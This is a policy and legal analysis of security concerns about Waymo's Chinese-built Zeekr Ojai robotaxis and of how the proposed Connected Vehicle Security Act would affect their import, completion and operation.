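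Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, said she would have to examine a van herself to know whether Waymo's account was true. She thought it entirely possible that China had installed sensors that record data and send it back, according to the Indian news site Punjabi Jagran (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Keep Chinese autonomous vehicles off the road* goes further and treats any Chinese machinery in a Waymo as an opportunity to collect intelligence.

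An inspection that found nothing wrong would not rule out later security problems, because the vans will need spare parts and software fixes for years, and Zeekr is the obvious source of both. A replacement controller can contain different code from the original. In an interview with CBT News, Moreno argued more broadly against dependence on Chinese vehicle technology, calling it "automotive fentanyl" and warning that an adversary could exploit such systems remotely.

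The purchases also give money to a company that American policymakers are trying to keep out. The Office of Senator Moreno's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) names Geely as a threat and describes cheap Chinese cars as heavily subsidized. Building the Ojai may also teach Zeekr how to make robotaxis for other customers. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, two supporters of the House bill, accuse Chinese carmakers of using slave labor. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Senator Rick Scott raised the same concern about Zeekr's suppliers in a 2024 letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

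Moreno's charge of a back door combines two points. Waymo can comply fully with the rule and still run thousands of driverless vehicles whose brakes, steering and batteries come from a company subject to Chinese law. The rule also excludes firmware, even though the Commerce Department admits that firmware poses a risk.

### Geely's links to the Chinese state

Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The conference advises the government and links the Communist Party with business and other groups. Li was also a delegate to China's legislature until 2023 and has been a vice chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the party's business association.

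These posts show that Li is close to the party, but the heads of large private companies in China often hold similar ones. The posts are not evidence that officials direct Zeekr's engineering or have tampered with a van. The legal duty to help the security services is more worrying, because it would apply to Zeekr whatever posts its chairman held.

### Waymo's case

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peters warned Geely and other Chinese carmakers in September 2024 that vehicle sensors could map infrastructure and track Americans. Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher told the Washington Free Beacon that the company shared their concerns, but that these risks come from Chinese-developed driving and connectivity technology. Waymo supplies the Ojai's sensors, driving computers and connectivity itself. According to Punjabi Jagran, the company also says that it tests its vehicles' security and gives Zeekr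 no rider information, vehicle telemetry, source code or data from the driving system.

Several of the critics' warnings fit a Chinese robotaxi better than the Ojai. The handout from the Office of Senator Moreno describes what could happen if companies such as Geely "control this technology" inside vehicles. Moolenaar's phrase "rolling data collection devices", in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar and Moreno Discuss Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026), refers to sensors, cameras and microphones, which on the Ojai are Waymo's. Blaze Media calls Waymo's robotaxis "mobile intelligence machines", a description that would apply equally to a Hyundai built in Georgia.

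The accusation that Waymo is bypassing the rule is also weaker than it sounds, because the division of work predates the rule and the Commerce Department chose to exclude systems such as battery management from it. Moreno would have a better argument if he said the rule is too narrow, but that would be a criticism of the department more than of Waymo.

### Who has checked the vans

No independent security assessment of the Ojai appears to be public. In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) asks who is checking Waymo's claims. So far, only Waymo itself is known to be checking them, and it has not published its test methods or results.

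Peña told the committee about one outside audit, by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. The company examined Waymo's safety case, a structured argument that the Waymo Driver is safe enough to deploy, and found that the program followed industry standards. Peña described the audit as a review of how Waymo assesses safety and did not claim that the auditors had looked for hidden radios or hostile code in Zeekr's parts.

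A convincing assessment would start with vans picked at random at the port, before Waymo had worked on them. Inspectors could take them apart, measure any radio signals and extract the code from the controllers. They would have to repeat some of these checks whenever Zeekr changed a part or the software. They could still miss a well-hidden flaw, but they could determine whether the vans arrive with ordinary communications equipment, the question that matters most to Waymo's legal position.

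### Data collection

Removing the communications equipment eliminates Zeekr's normal way of collecting data from a van on the road. Zeekr's controllers may still record speed, battery condition and faults, but they cannot transmit this data without a radio. The cameras and microphones feed Waymo's computers, and Waymo controls the connection from those computers.

A hidden transmitter, as Cummings suggests, would get round this. It would need power, an antenna and access to a network, and it would have to go unnoticed in thousands of vans that Waymo owns and takes into its own workshop. That seems unlikely, especially as discovery would endanger Geely's other American business, including Volvo. More simply, Zeekr could obtain records from a van if Waymo sent back a faulty controller for repair without erasing it. Waymo has not said how it handles returned parts.

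Waymo itself holds the larger store of data. At the hearing, Senator John Curtis of Utah called the amount that a fleet with 29 cameras per vehicle could collect "staggering", though that is the number on the Jaguar, and the Ojai has 13. Peña said that Waymo collects data on the road only to improve its driving system and gives recordings to the police only under a valid legal order. Chinese hackers might well want this data, but they would have to break into Waymo's systems to get it, and buying vans from another country would not prevent that.

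### Remote control

Zeekr's brake and steering controllers have no radio of their own, so they cannot receive commands directly from Ningbo or Beijing. This greatly reduces the risk of remote control, but the van still connects to outside networks through Waymo's equipment, and the Waymo Driver sends commands to those controllers.

Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked Peña about this kind of attack. Peña replied that Waymo protects the vehicle's safety-critical systems from external connections, so that nobody can hack in and drive it remotely. He said he knew of no case in which someone had gained access to a vehicle's data or controls. Moravy said that two people with separate keys must approve any firmware before a Tesla will accept it, and that the company pays outsiders to try to break in.

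Waymo updates its driving software, so Peña's assurance cannot mean that nothing from outside ever affects how the van drives. He told the committee that a safety board must approve every update. An attacker who could insert code into an approved update might still influence the van, and Waymo's vehicles built by Jaguar or Hyundai have the same weakness.

Zeekr's part in such an attack would probably be secondary. Since Zeekr must report software flaws to the Chinese authorities, Chinese hackers might know of a flaw in one of the van's controllers, but they would have to get through Waymo's defenses before they could exploit it remotely. An attacker who had taken over the Waymo Driver could brake and steer without any flaw in Zeekr's code. Such a flaw could still make the attack worse, for example by letting hostile code remain in a controller after Waymo had cleaned its own computers.

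### Hidden faults in parts

A fault in the battery, motor or brakes can cause harm without a network connection, so removing the modem leaves most of this risk in place. Someone at Zeekr or one of its suppliers could program a controller to fail after a certain date or mileage. If every van had the same code, many could stop at about the same time.

Without the radio, a saboteur would have to choose in advance the date or mileage at which the planted code would activate, and could not wait for a political crisis. A hidden receiver would remove that limit, and it would be harder to detect than a transmitter because it gives off very little signal. There is no public evidence of either in an Ojai.

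Ordinary defects are much more likely than deliberate ones, and Zeekr's 2025 recalls show that these vans have already had some. Any manufacturer's vehicles can have defects, but with Zeekr, Waymo may have to ask a Chinese company for the repair, and an outsider would struggle to tell a deliberate weakness from a mistake.

How well Waymo can check a repair depends partly on whether it can read Zeekr's source code. Waymo says it gives Zeekr none of its own code, but it has not said whether it receives Zeekr's. If it gets only the compiled version, which a machine can run but people find hard to read, its engineers can test how a controller behaves but would find it much harder to prove that the code contains nothing else. Zeekr cannot send an update straight to a van, though, because of the missing modem, so Waymo has the chance to examine it first.

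### Dependence on Zeekr

Removing the communications equipment does not protect Waymo's supply of vans. China could restrict exports of the vans or their parts, Zeekr could stop production, or Washington could block the imports. Peña told Moreno that Waymo buys from Geely to have a stable supply. When Blackburn asked earlier in the hearing whether supply chains were a constraint, he acknowledged that Waymo likes to have a stable supply and that "it does affect us".

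A sudden stop in supply in late 2026 would hurt Waymo's expansion more than its existing service. Ojais were still a small minority of the fleet in October, and Waymo could prepare the thousands more vans already in the country for service or take parts from them. The risk will grow as Ojais become a larger share of the fleet. Some spare parts may be available from other Zeekr models with the same hardware, but parts unique to the Ojai would be harder to replace.

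In the longer term, Waymo could switch to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Axios names as a possible replacement if the US government blocks Chinese-built vehicles. Waymo could then keep expanding without Zeekr, but Ojais already on the road would still need parts such as brake controllers and body panels. Waymo has not disclosed how many spare parts it holds or what Zeekr has promised to provide.

The purchases support Geely whether or not the vans can communicate. At the reported value of $38,000 each, 5,100 vans would be worth about $194 million. That is little for a carmaker of Geely's size, and less than the US government would collect in duty on the same vans. Moreno's point about jobs is stronger, because some of the jobs needed for the Ojai are in Ningbo. Peña cited research suggesting that every 1,000 autonomous vehicles require 190 jobs, half of them in development and production.

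## The bill to ban vehicles made in China

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would ban vehicles made in China, so it would matter little whether the Ojai can communicate when it arrives. The bill was not law as of 6 December 2026. The House of Representatives could vote on it in the week of 7 December, and the ban on vehicles would start on 1 January 2027.

If the bill passes, Waymo could very probably keep running the Ojais that already carry passengers, but Zeekr could no longer ship new ones for passenger service. The bill's effect on vans that have landed but still lack Waymo's equipment is harder to judge. There may be about 3,000 of them by the end of the year.

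### From introduction to the House agenda

Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4429, on 29 April 2026. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced the House bill, H.R. 8730, on 11 May. Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* describes the two bills as identical. The House referred its bill to three committees: Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Foreign Affairs.

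The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July. *Slotkin, Moreno Bill to Protect National & Economic Security from Chinese Vehicles* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes the committee's support as unanimous. *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations* (Senate Commerce Committee) records a voice vote, so there is no list of how each senator voted. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, let the bill through but warned in his prepared remarks against "an indiscriminate measure" and hoped for "some tweaks". *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Cruz said elsewhere that the bill would struggle to become law unless its sponsors narrowed it.

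The changes took more than four months. On 2 December, Moreno, Slotkin, Moolenaar and Dingell announced an agreement between the two chambers. Slotkin called it a deal in principle, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Moreno expected the House to vote first and the Senate soon afterwards, Claims Journal reported in *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026).

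House leaders plan to bring up the bill under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of the members voting. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* cites a Politico report that the bill has enough support in the House.

The bill's passage is less certain in the Senate. The sponsors hope to pass it there by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to Claims Journal's *Mercedes-Benz, UAW Back Revised Legislation to Ban Chinese Vehicles in US* (2026), Slotkin has said that 99 senators are believed to back the bill, and the only doubtful one is Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican. If Paul objected, the Senate could still pass the bill, but doing so would take several days of floor time in a crowded month. The bill will expire if it has not passed by the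 time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The president would then have to sign it. Stumpf notes that President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America, which the bill would forbid. He might therefore not sign it, though two-thirds majorities in both chambers could override a veto.

### Supporters and objectors

The sponsors cite both jobs and security. Moolenaar wants to act before cheap Chinese cars undercut American ones as they have in Europe, where Chinese brands held 14.6% of the market in September, according to Stumpf. Dingell blames subsidies and unfair trade practices. Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reported that Moreno called Chinese cars a "massive national security threat" at the committee meeting.

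The bill has the rare backing of both carmakers and their unions. The United Auto Workers called it "a matter of existential urgency". The Teamsters, whose members include many drivers, endorsed the December agreement two days after the sponsors announced it. IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026) also lists as supporters the machinists' and steelworkers' unions and MEMA, which represents parts suppliers. General Motors praised the committee vote in a statement collected by the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026). In September, an American carmakers' group urged Congress to ban Chinese vehicles, warning that the cars can send data to Beijing (CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S.*).

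Some supporters had reservations about the details. The car dealers' association, NADA (2026), strongly backed the bill's goals but said it would look for unintended consequences. Several carmakers had welcomed the bill in May but asked to work on its wording.

Most of the objections Li reports were about companies other than Waymo. The bill could apply to European carmakers with Chinese shareholders and raise costs for American makers of electric cars. Mercedes-Benz was the obvious European example. The state-owned carmaker BAIC and Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, each hold nearly 10% of it, which puts Chinese ownership just under 20%, above the 15% limit in the July version of the bill.

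The December version raises the limit to 20% for the first few years, and Mercedes-Benz now supports the bill. The reported changes help companies that have Chinese shareholders but build their cars outside China. Waymo, a US-owned company using a car built in China, has received no comparable relief for the Ojai.

The cost to everyone else is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office found that the Senate version would impose a mandate on private companies but could not determine the mandate's cost. Stumpf says consumers would go without cheap, well-equipped cars that Mexicans can already buy.

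### How the introduced bill treats a base vehicle

Waymo argues that a van without communications equipment is not a connected vehicle under the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule when it enters the United States. The April bill from the Office of Senator Moreno contradicts that argument in two places.

The first is the definition of a connected vehicle, which covers any vehicle "designed, manufactured, or originally equipped" to communicate wirelessly, even if someone has disabled or removed the equipment before import. Geely's engineers designed the Ojai as a robotaxi, which has to communicate with its operator, so Waymo would find it very hard to argue that the van wasn't designed to communicate wirelessly.

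The ban covers any connected vehicle made or designed in a covered country, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It applies even if the vehicle arrives without restricted software or hardware, whether those parts were removed beforehand or "will be installed after importation." The last phrase brings to mind Waymo's plant in Mesa, though the bill does not name Waymo.

The bill also defines a vehicle's country of origin as the country where the vehicle was made, or any country whose government has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it. Zeekr is under Chinese jurisdiction, so the Ojai would still count as Chinese if Zeekr moved production from Ningbo to another of its factories, even one in the United States. A separate clause bans vehicles from any manufacturer more than 15% owned or controlled by Chinese companies.

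The table compares the provisions that affect the Ojai in the bill's three versions. The December column is based on EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) and Claims Journal.

| Provision | Introduced, April | Committee, July | House text, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles banned | Connected vehicles made or designed in a covered country | Connected vehicles from or controlled by a covered country | Motor vehicles primarily designed or made in a covered country, or by a "foreign entity of concern" |
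| Who must obey | Anyone | No change reported | "Covered entities" |
| Equipment removed before import or fitted later | Makes no difference | No change reported | Not mentioned in press accounts |
| Limit on Chinese ownership of the maker | 15% | 15% | 20% until 2029, 15% from 2030, with waivers |
| Start of the vehicle ban | 1 January 2027 | Phased, dates not reported | 1 January 2027 |
| Minimum penalty | $1.5 million or five times the transaction | No change reported | The same |
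| Expiry | None | No change reported | 15 years after enactment, renewable |

The committee's version is the least clear of the three. Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026) describes the main amendment as technical and clarifying, but the committee lists it as a substitute by Moreno, which means it replaces the bill's whole text. Cruz's remarks that day referred to "foreign entities of concern", a phrase that is absent from the April bill and reappears in December, so the changes were probably more than technical. The other amendment, from Senator Maria Cantwell, asks for a report on airbags in used cars and does not affect the Ojai.

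### What changed in December

According to EconoTimes, the December text refers to motor vehicles, while the April bill referred to connected vehicles. If the ban itself covers motor vehicles, Waymo's argument about communications equipment fails even without the special clause on parts removed or fitted later, because a van with no radio is still a motor vehicle.

The word "primarily" is also new, and Waymo might try to use it. A finished Ojai consists of a $38,000 van and, by press estimates, $20,000 to $25,000 of Waymo's equipment, so Zeekr accounts for 60% to 66% of the value. Morgan Stanley puts the equipment at $85,000, which would reduce Zeekr's share to 31%, and Waymo could then claim that the finished vehicle is primarily American. But customs officers would assess the van as it comes off the ship, which Zeekr made entirely.

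The Ojai's Swedish design work does not help it avoid the ban either. The December text reportedly also covers vehicles primarily designed or made by a foreign entity of concern, wherever the work took place. Geely controls the Gothenburg engineering center, and the definition of "foreign entity of concern" would probably include Geely, since the bill's sponsors had singled it out as a threat.

The same wording would rule out an option that the April bill arguably allowed, which was for a company such as Magna, Waymo's Canadian partner at Mesa, to build the Ojai in America under license from Geely. The April ban on vehicles might not have applied, because the manufacturer would not have been Chinese and the design came from Sweden. Under the December text, Geely's design would be enough to exclude the van. There is no sign that Waymo was considering this option.

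Commerce could waive the December text's ownership limit for individual carmakers, but that would not help a van built in Ningbo, because the bill would also ban it for coming from China.

The ban would last until about 2042, and the commerce secretary could then extend it by five years at a time after public comment and notice to Congress. The expiry date matters little for Waymo because any Ojai on the road today will have worn out long before then.

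### Whether Waymo is a covered entity

The April bill bans certain acts no matter who commits them. The December text applies to "covered entities." Waymo's obligations depend on what that term means, but neither EconoTimes nor Claims Journal defines it.

Covered entities may be companies with too much Chinese ownership. Waymo belongs to Alphabet and would fall outside that definition, so it could keep importing Ojais in its own name. Zeekr could not sell them to Waymo inside the United States, but the two companies could complete the sale in China.

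This reading is unlikely. It would let any American dealer import cars from BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, and the sponsors say they want to keep those cars out. The text also seems to use "foreign entity of concern" for the Chinese companies themselves, so a second term for the same group would hardly be necessary.

Covered entities are more likely to be businesses that make, import or sell vehicles than private individuals. Waymo would then be covered if it imports the vans, or as the company that completes them in Arizona. If Zeekr or an agent imports them, the ban would apply to that importer, and Waymo would still lose its supply.

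Waymo's best hope is a definition limited to companies that sell vehicles to the public. Waymo sells rides, so under the Commerce Department's rule it could argue that it never sells a vehicle. That argument wouldn't help with imports under the April bill, which bans importing separately from selling and has no exception for a company that keeps the vehicles in its own fleet. EconoTimes' description of the December text also lists importing and selling as separate acts.

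### Exemptions and permissions

The April bill has no exemption for existing contracts, so the 2021 partnership would not protect later deliveries. It also has no general exemption for unfinished vehicles or company fleets. Press accounts of the December text mention none of these exemptions, but short news articles could easily leave out one that mattered to only one company.

Under an exception in the bill, an American company less than 25% owned by Chinese interests may import a banned vehicle for the "sole purpose" of testing and evaluation. Waymo should qualify and could import a few vans for engineering work. The exception would not cover a van that also carried passengers, because testing would not be its only purpose.

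Waymo could also ask Commerce to authorize its imports. The April bill allows this only on clear and convincing evidence that the import creates no undue risk of data theft or remote control, no risk to critical infrastructure and no risk to the country's industrial base. Waymo has a reasonable answer on data, but the industrial base test would be much harder to meet, since the sponsors object that Chinese-built vehicles replace American-built ones. Commerce would also have to give Congress 60 days' notice, so even an authorization granted on the day of enactment would not take effect before February 2027.

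Existing authorizations would remain valid until 2032 unless Commerce changed them, which would help Volvo. Waymo has no known authorization to preserve.

Another clause in the April bill might help Waymo more. It preserves any exception to the Commerce Department's rule and applies it to the new bans. The rule's restrictions on software and on Chinese-controlled manufacturers don't apply to vehicles from before model year 2027. Waymo could therefore argue that the new law also exempts a model year 2026 Ojai, even one that has not yet left Ningbo.

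The government would answer that the old rule never banned vehicles for being made in China, so it has no exception to such a ban for Congress to carry over. It could add that the bill's vehicle ban starts on a calendar date and doesn't mention model years. This seems the better argument, but the clause refers to all the bill's main prohibitions, and a court could take it literally. According to EconoTimes, only the software ban in the December text depends on the model year, which further weakens Waymo's argument.

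### An Ojai already carrying riders

The April bill bans importing, making, selling and reselling the vehicles it covers, and introducing them into interstate commerce, but it does not ban driving them. Unlike the Commerce Department's rule, it also does not define a sale to include commercial operations, so selling rides in an existing Ojai should remain legal. The December text reportedly covers making, importing and selling, which leads to the same result.

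Waymo could keep repairing these vans. The April bill's ban on Chinese connectivity hardware starts in 2030 and exempts parts for repairing vehicles of earlier model years. The exemption matters because the bill counts airbags, seat belts and the electronics inside a battery pack as connectivity hardware. If an Ojai needed a new battery controller in 2031, Waymo could still get one from Zeekr.

Waymo could probably sell its old vans too, since the definition of resale excludes vehicles that a company acquired for its own use.

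Under the April bill, Commerce could still order existing Ojais off the road later. The bill would let the department write regulations against specific transactions that it considers a threat, and the bill counts use, repairs and software updates as transactions. Commerce would have to go through a formal rulemaking and notify the companies involved, so Waymo would have some warning.

### An Ojai imported but not fitted out

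About 5,100 Ojais may have arrived in the US by the end of 2026. By August, about 900 had been finished, counting those in service and those parked at Mesa. If the plant kept up the rate of 250 vehicles a month reported in June and worked only on Ojais, it would have finished about 2,000 by 1 January. About 3,100 vans, with a landed cost of about $268 million, would still be unfinished.

The vans were imported legally, and neither version of the bill appears to undo that. But both versions also ban manufacturing the vehicles they cover. Under the Commerce Department's rule, fitting a self-driving system counts as manufacturing. If the new law followed that approach, each van that Waymo completed after 1 January could be a violation.

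Waymo could fairly reply that the April bill already counts the van as a connected vehicle when it leaves Ningbo, so Zeekr has manufactured it by then and Waymo is only adding equipment. The clause about parts fitted after importation supports this reply, because it explains why the import is illegal but does not forbid fitting the parts.

The December wording looks worse for Waymo. EconoTimes says it would bar companies from manufacturing vehicles in the United States that are primarily designed or manufactured in China. A vehicle made mostly in China can also be manufactured in the United States only if it is finished there, as the Ojai is at Mesa. This reading relies heavily on a journalist's paraphrase, and the sponsors may have been thinking only of Chinese carmakers opening American factories.

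Misjudging the bill could cost Waymo billions of dollars. The minimum penalty of $1.5 million is higher than five times the value of a $38,000 van, which is $190,000, so the minimum would apply to each van if every one counted as a separate transaction. Penalties for 3,100 vans would then total $4.65 billion, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

The April bill lets a company ask Commerce in advance for a binding ruling, which the department must issue within 45 days of a clear application. Waymo would presumably stop fitting out Ojais while it waited, unless its lawyers were very confident. It could also finish as many as possible before the end of the year, but at the June rate that would be only a couple of hundred.

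Waymo would have a stronger case for vans that were finished but had not yet carried anyone. The government would have to argue that sending a van from Arizona to Denver introduced it into interstate commerce for the first time, even though the van had already crossed the Pacific and a state line to reach Mesa.

### An Ojai still in Ningbo on 1 January

The April bill would bar Zeekr from sending this van for passenger service, and the December bill almost certainly would too. The van could enter the country only under the testing exception, with an authorization, or through the uncertain argument about model years.

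The April bill treats a van as imported when it arrives in the country. It borrows its definition of importation from federal drug law, where the term means bringing something into the country, whether or not customs treats that as an import. A van still on a ship in the Pacific on New Year's Day would therefore be too late, even if Waymo had paid for it months before. A van that reached an American foreign-trade zone on 31 December would be in time, even though nobody had yet paid duty on it.

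The crossing takes roughly two to three weeks, so the last safe departure would be around mid-December. The House might have voted by then, but the Senate and the president might not have acted. Waymo and Zeekr would have to decide whether to ship vans early without knowing whether the ban would become law.

Losing access to new vans might not slow Waymo down at first, because the vans already in the country would keep the Mesa plant busy for about a year at its June rate. So for most of 2027, permission to finish those vans would matter more to Waymo than permission to import new ones.

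### The military-bases measure

A separate proposal, Section 353 of the Senate committee's annual defense bill, would have the Department of War keep connected vehicles from adversary nations off military installations and other department property (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*).

Whether the Ojai would be covered depends on the definition, because the equipment that connects it is American but the rest of the vehicle was built in a Chinese factory. The restriction would matter most in San Diego, which has several large naval bases and where Waymo launched with only Ojais. Passengers might have to get out at the gate, a small inconvenience compared with an import ban. There is no evidence that Waymo's cars now drive onto the bases.

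### Replacing the Ojai with the Hyundai

Waymo has said it intends to comply, but that leaves open what it would do with unfinished vans and how it would replace the ones it could no longer import. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is the obvious replacement. Hyundai is South Korean and builds the car in Georgia, so the bans based on Chinese manufacture and ownership should not apply. Like every other carmaker, Hyundai would have to check the origin of its battery electronics and connectivity parts before the hardware ban starts in 2030.

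The Ioniq 5 is also much cheaper than an Ojai after duty, but it was still in testing in September, and Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

If Waymo could finish every Ojai already in the country, it would have about 8,800 vehicles, including its Jaguars. It would then need 11,200 Hyundais to reach its 2027 target of 20,000 vehicles, or more than 930 a month for a year. If it had to leave 3,100 Ojais unfinished, it would need 14,300 Hyundais, or nearly 1,200 a month. Mesa's reported output in June was far below either rate, and each month the Hyundai spends in testing raises the number needed per month afterward. If the bill passes, the 2027 target looks doubtful even with a smooth launch.

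The Hyundai is also an ordinary consumer car, without the Ojai's flat floor and sliding doors. Waymo built its current business on adapted consumer cars, so the difference should affect comfort and boarding more than whether the service works.

### Sending the vans overseas

Waymo could still buy vans from Zeekr for other countries, because the bill regulates the American market. A van shipped straight from Ningbo to London, where Waymo is testing Jaguars, would also avoid American duties. Waymo would need somewhere outside the United States to install its equipment, British approval for the vehicle, and probably a version with the steering wheel on the right.

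Waymo cannot deploy thousands of vans abroad soon, because it does not yet run a service of that size in any foreign city. Using the Ojai abroad could still keep it in production and put some of the design work to use.

Waymo might also send vans stranded in Arizona abroad. An importer that re-exported unused Ojais could get the other duties refunded, but it would lose the Section 232 tariff, about $29 million on 3,100 vans, and the cost of shipping them twice. Waymo would do better to export the vans without modifying them first and fit them out abroad, because the April bill bans manufacturing a covered vehicle in the United States, even for export.
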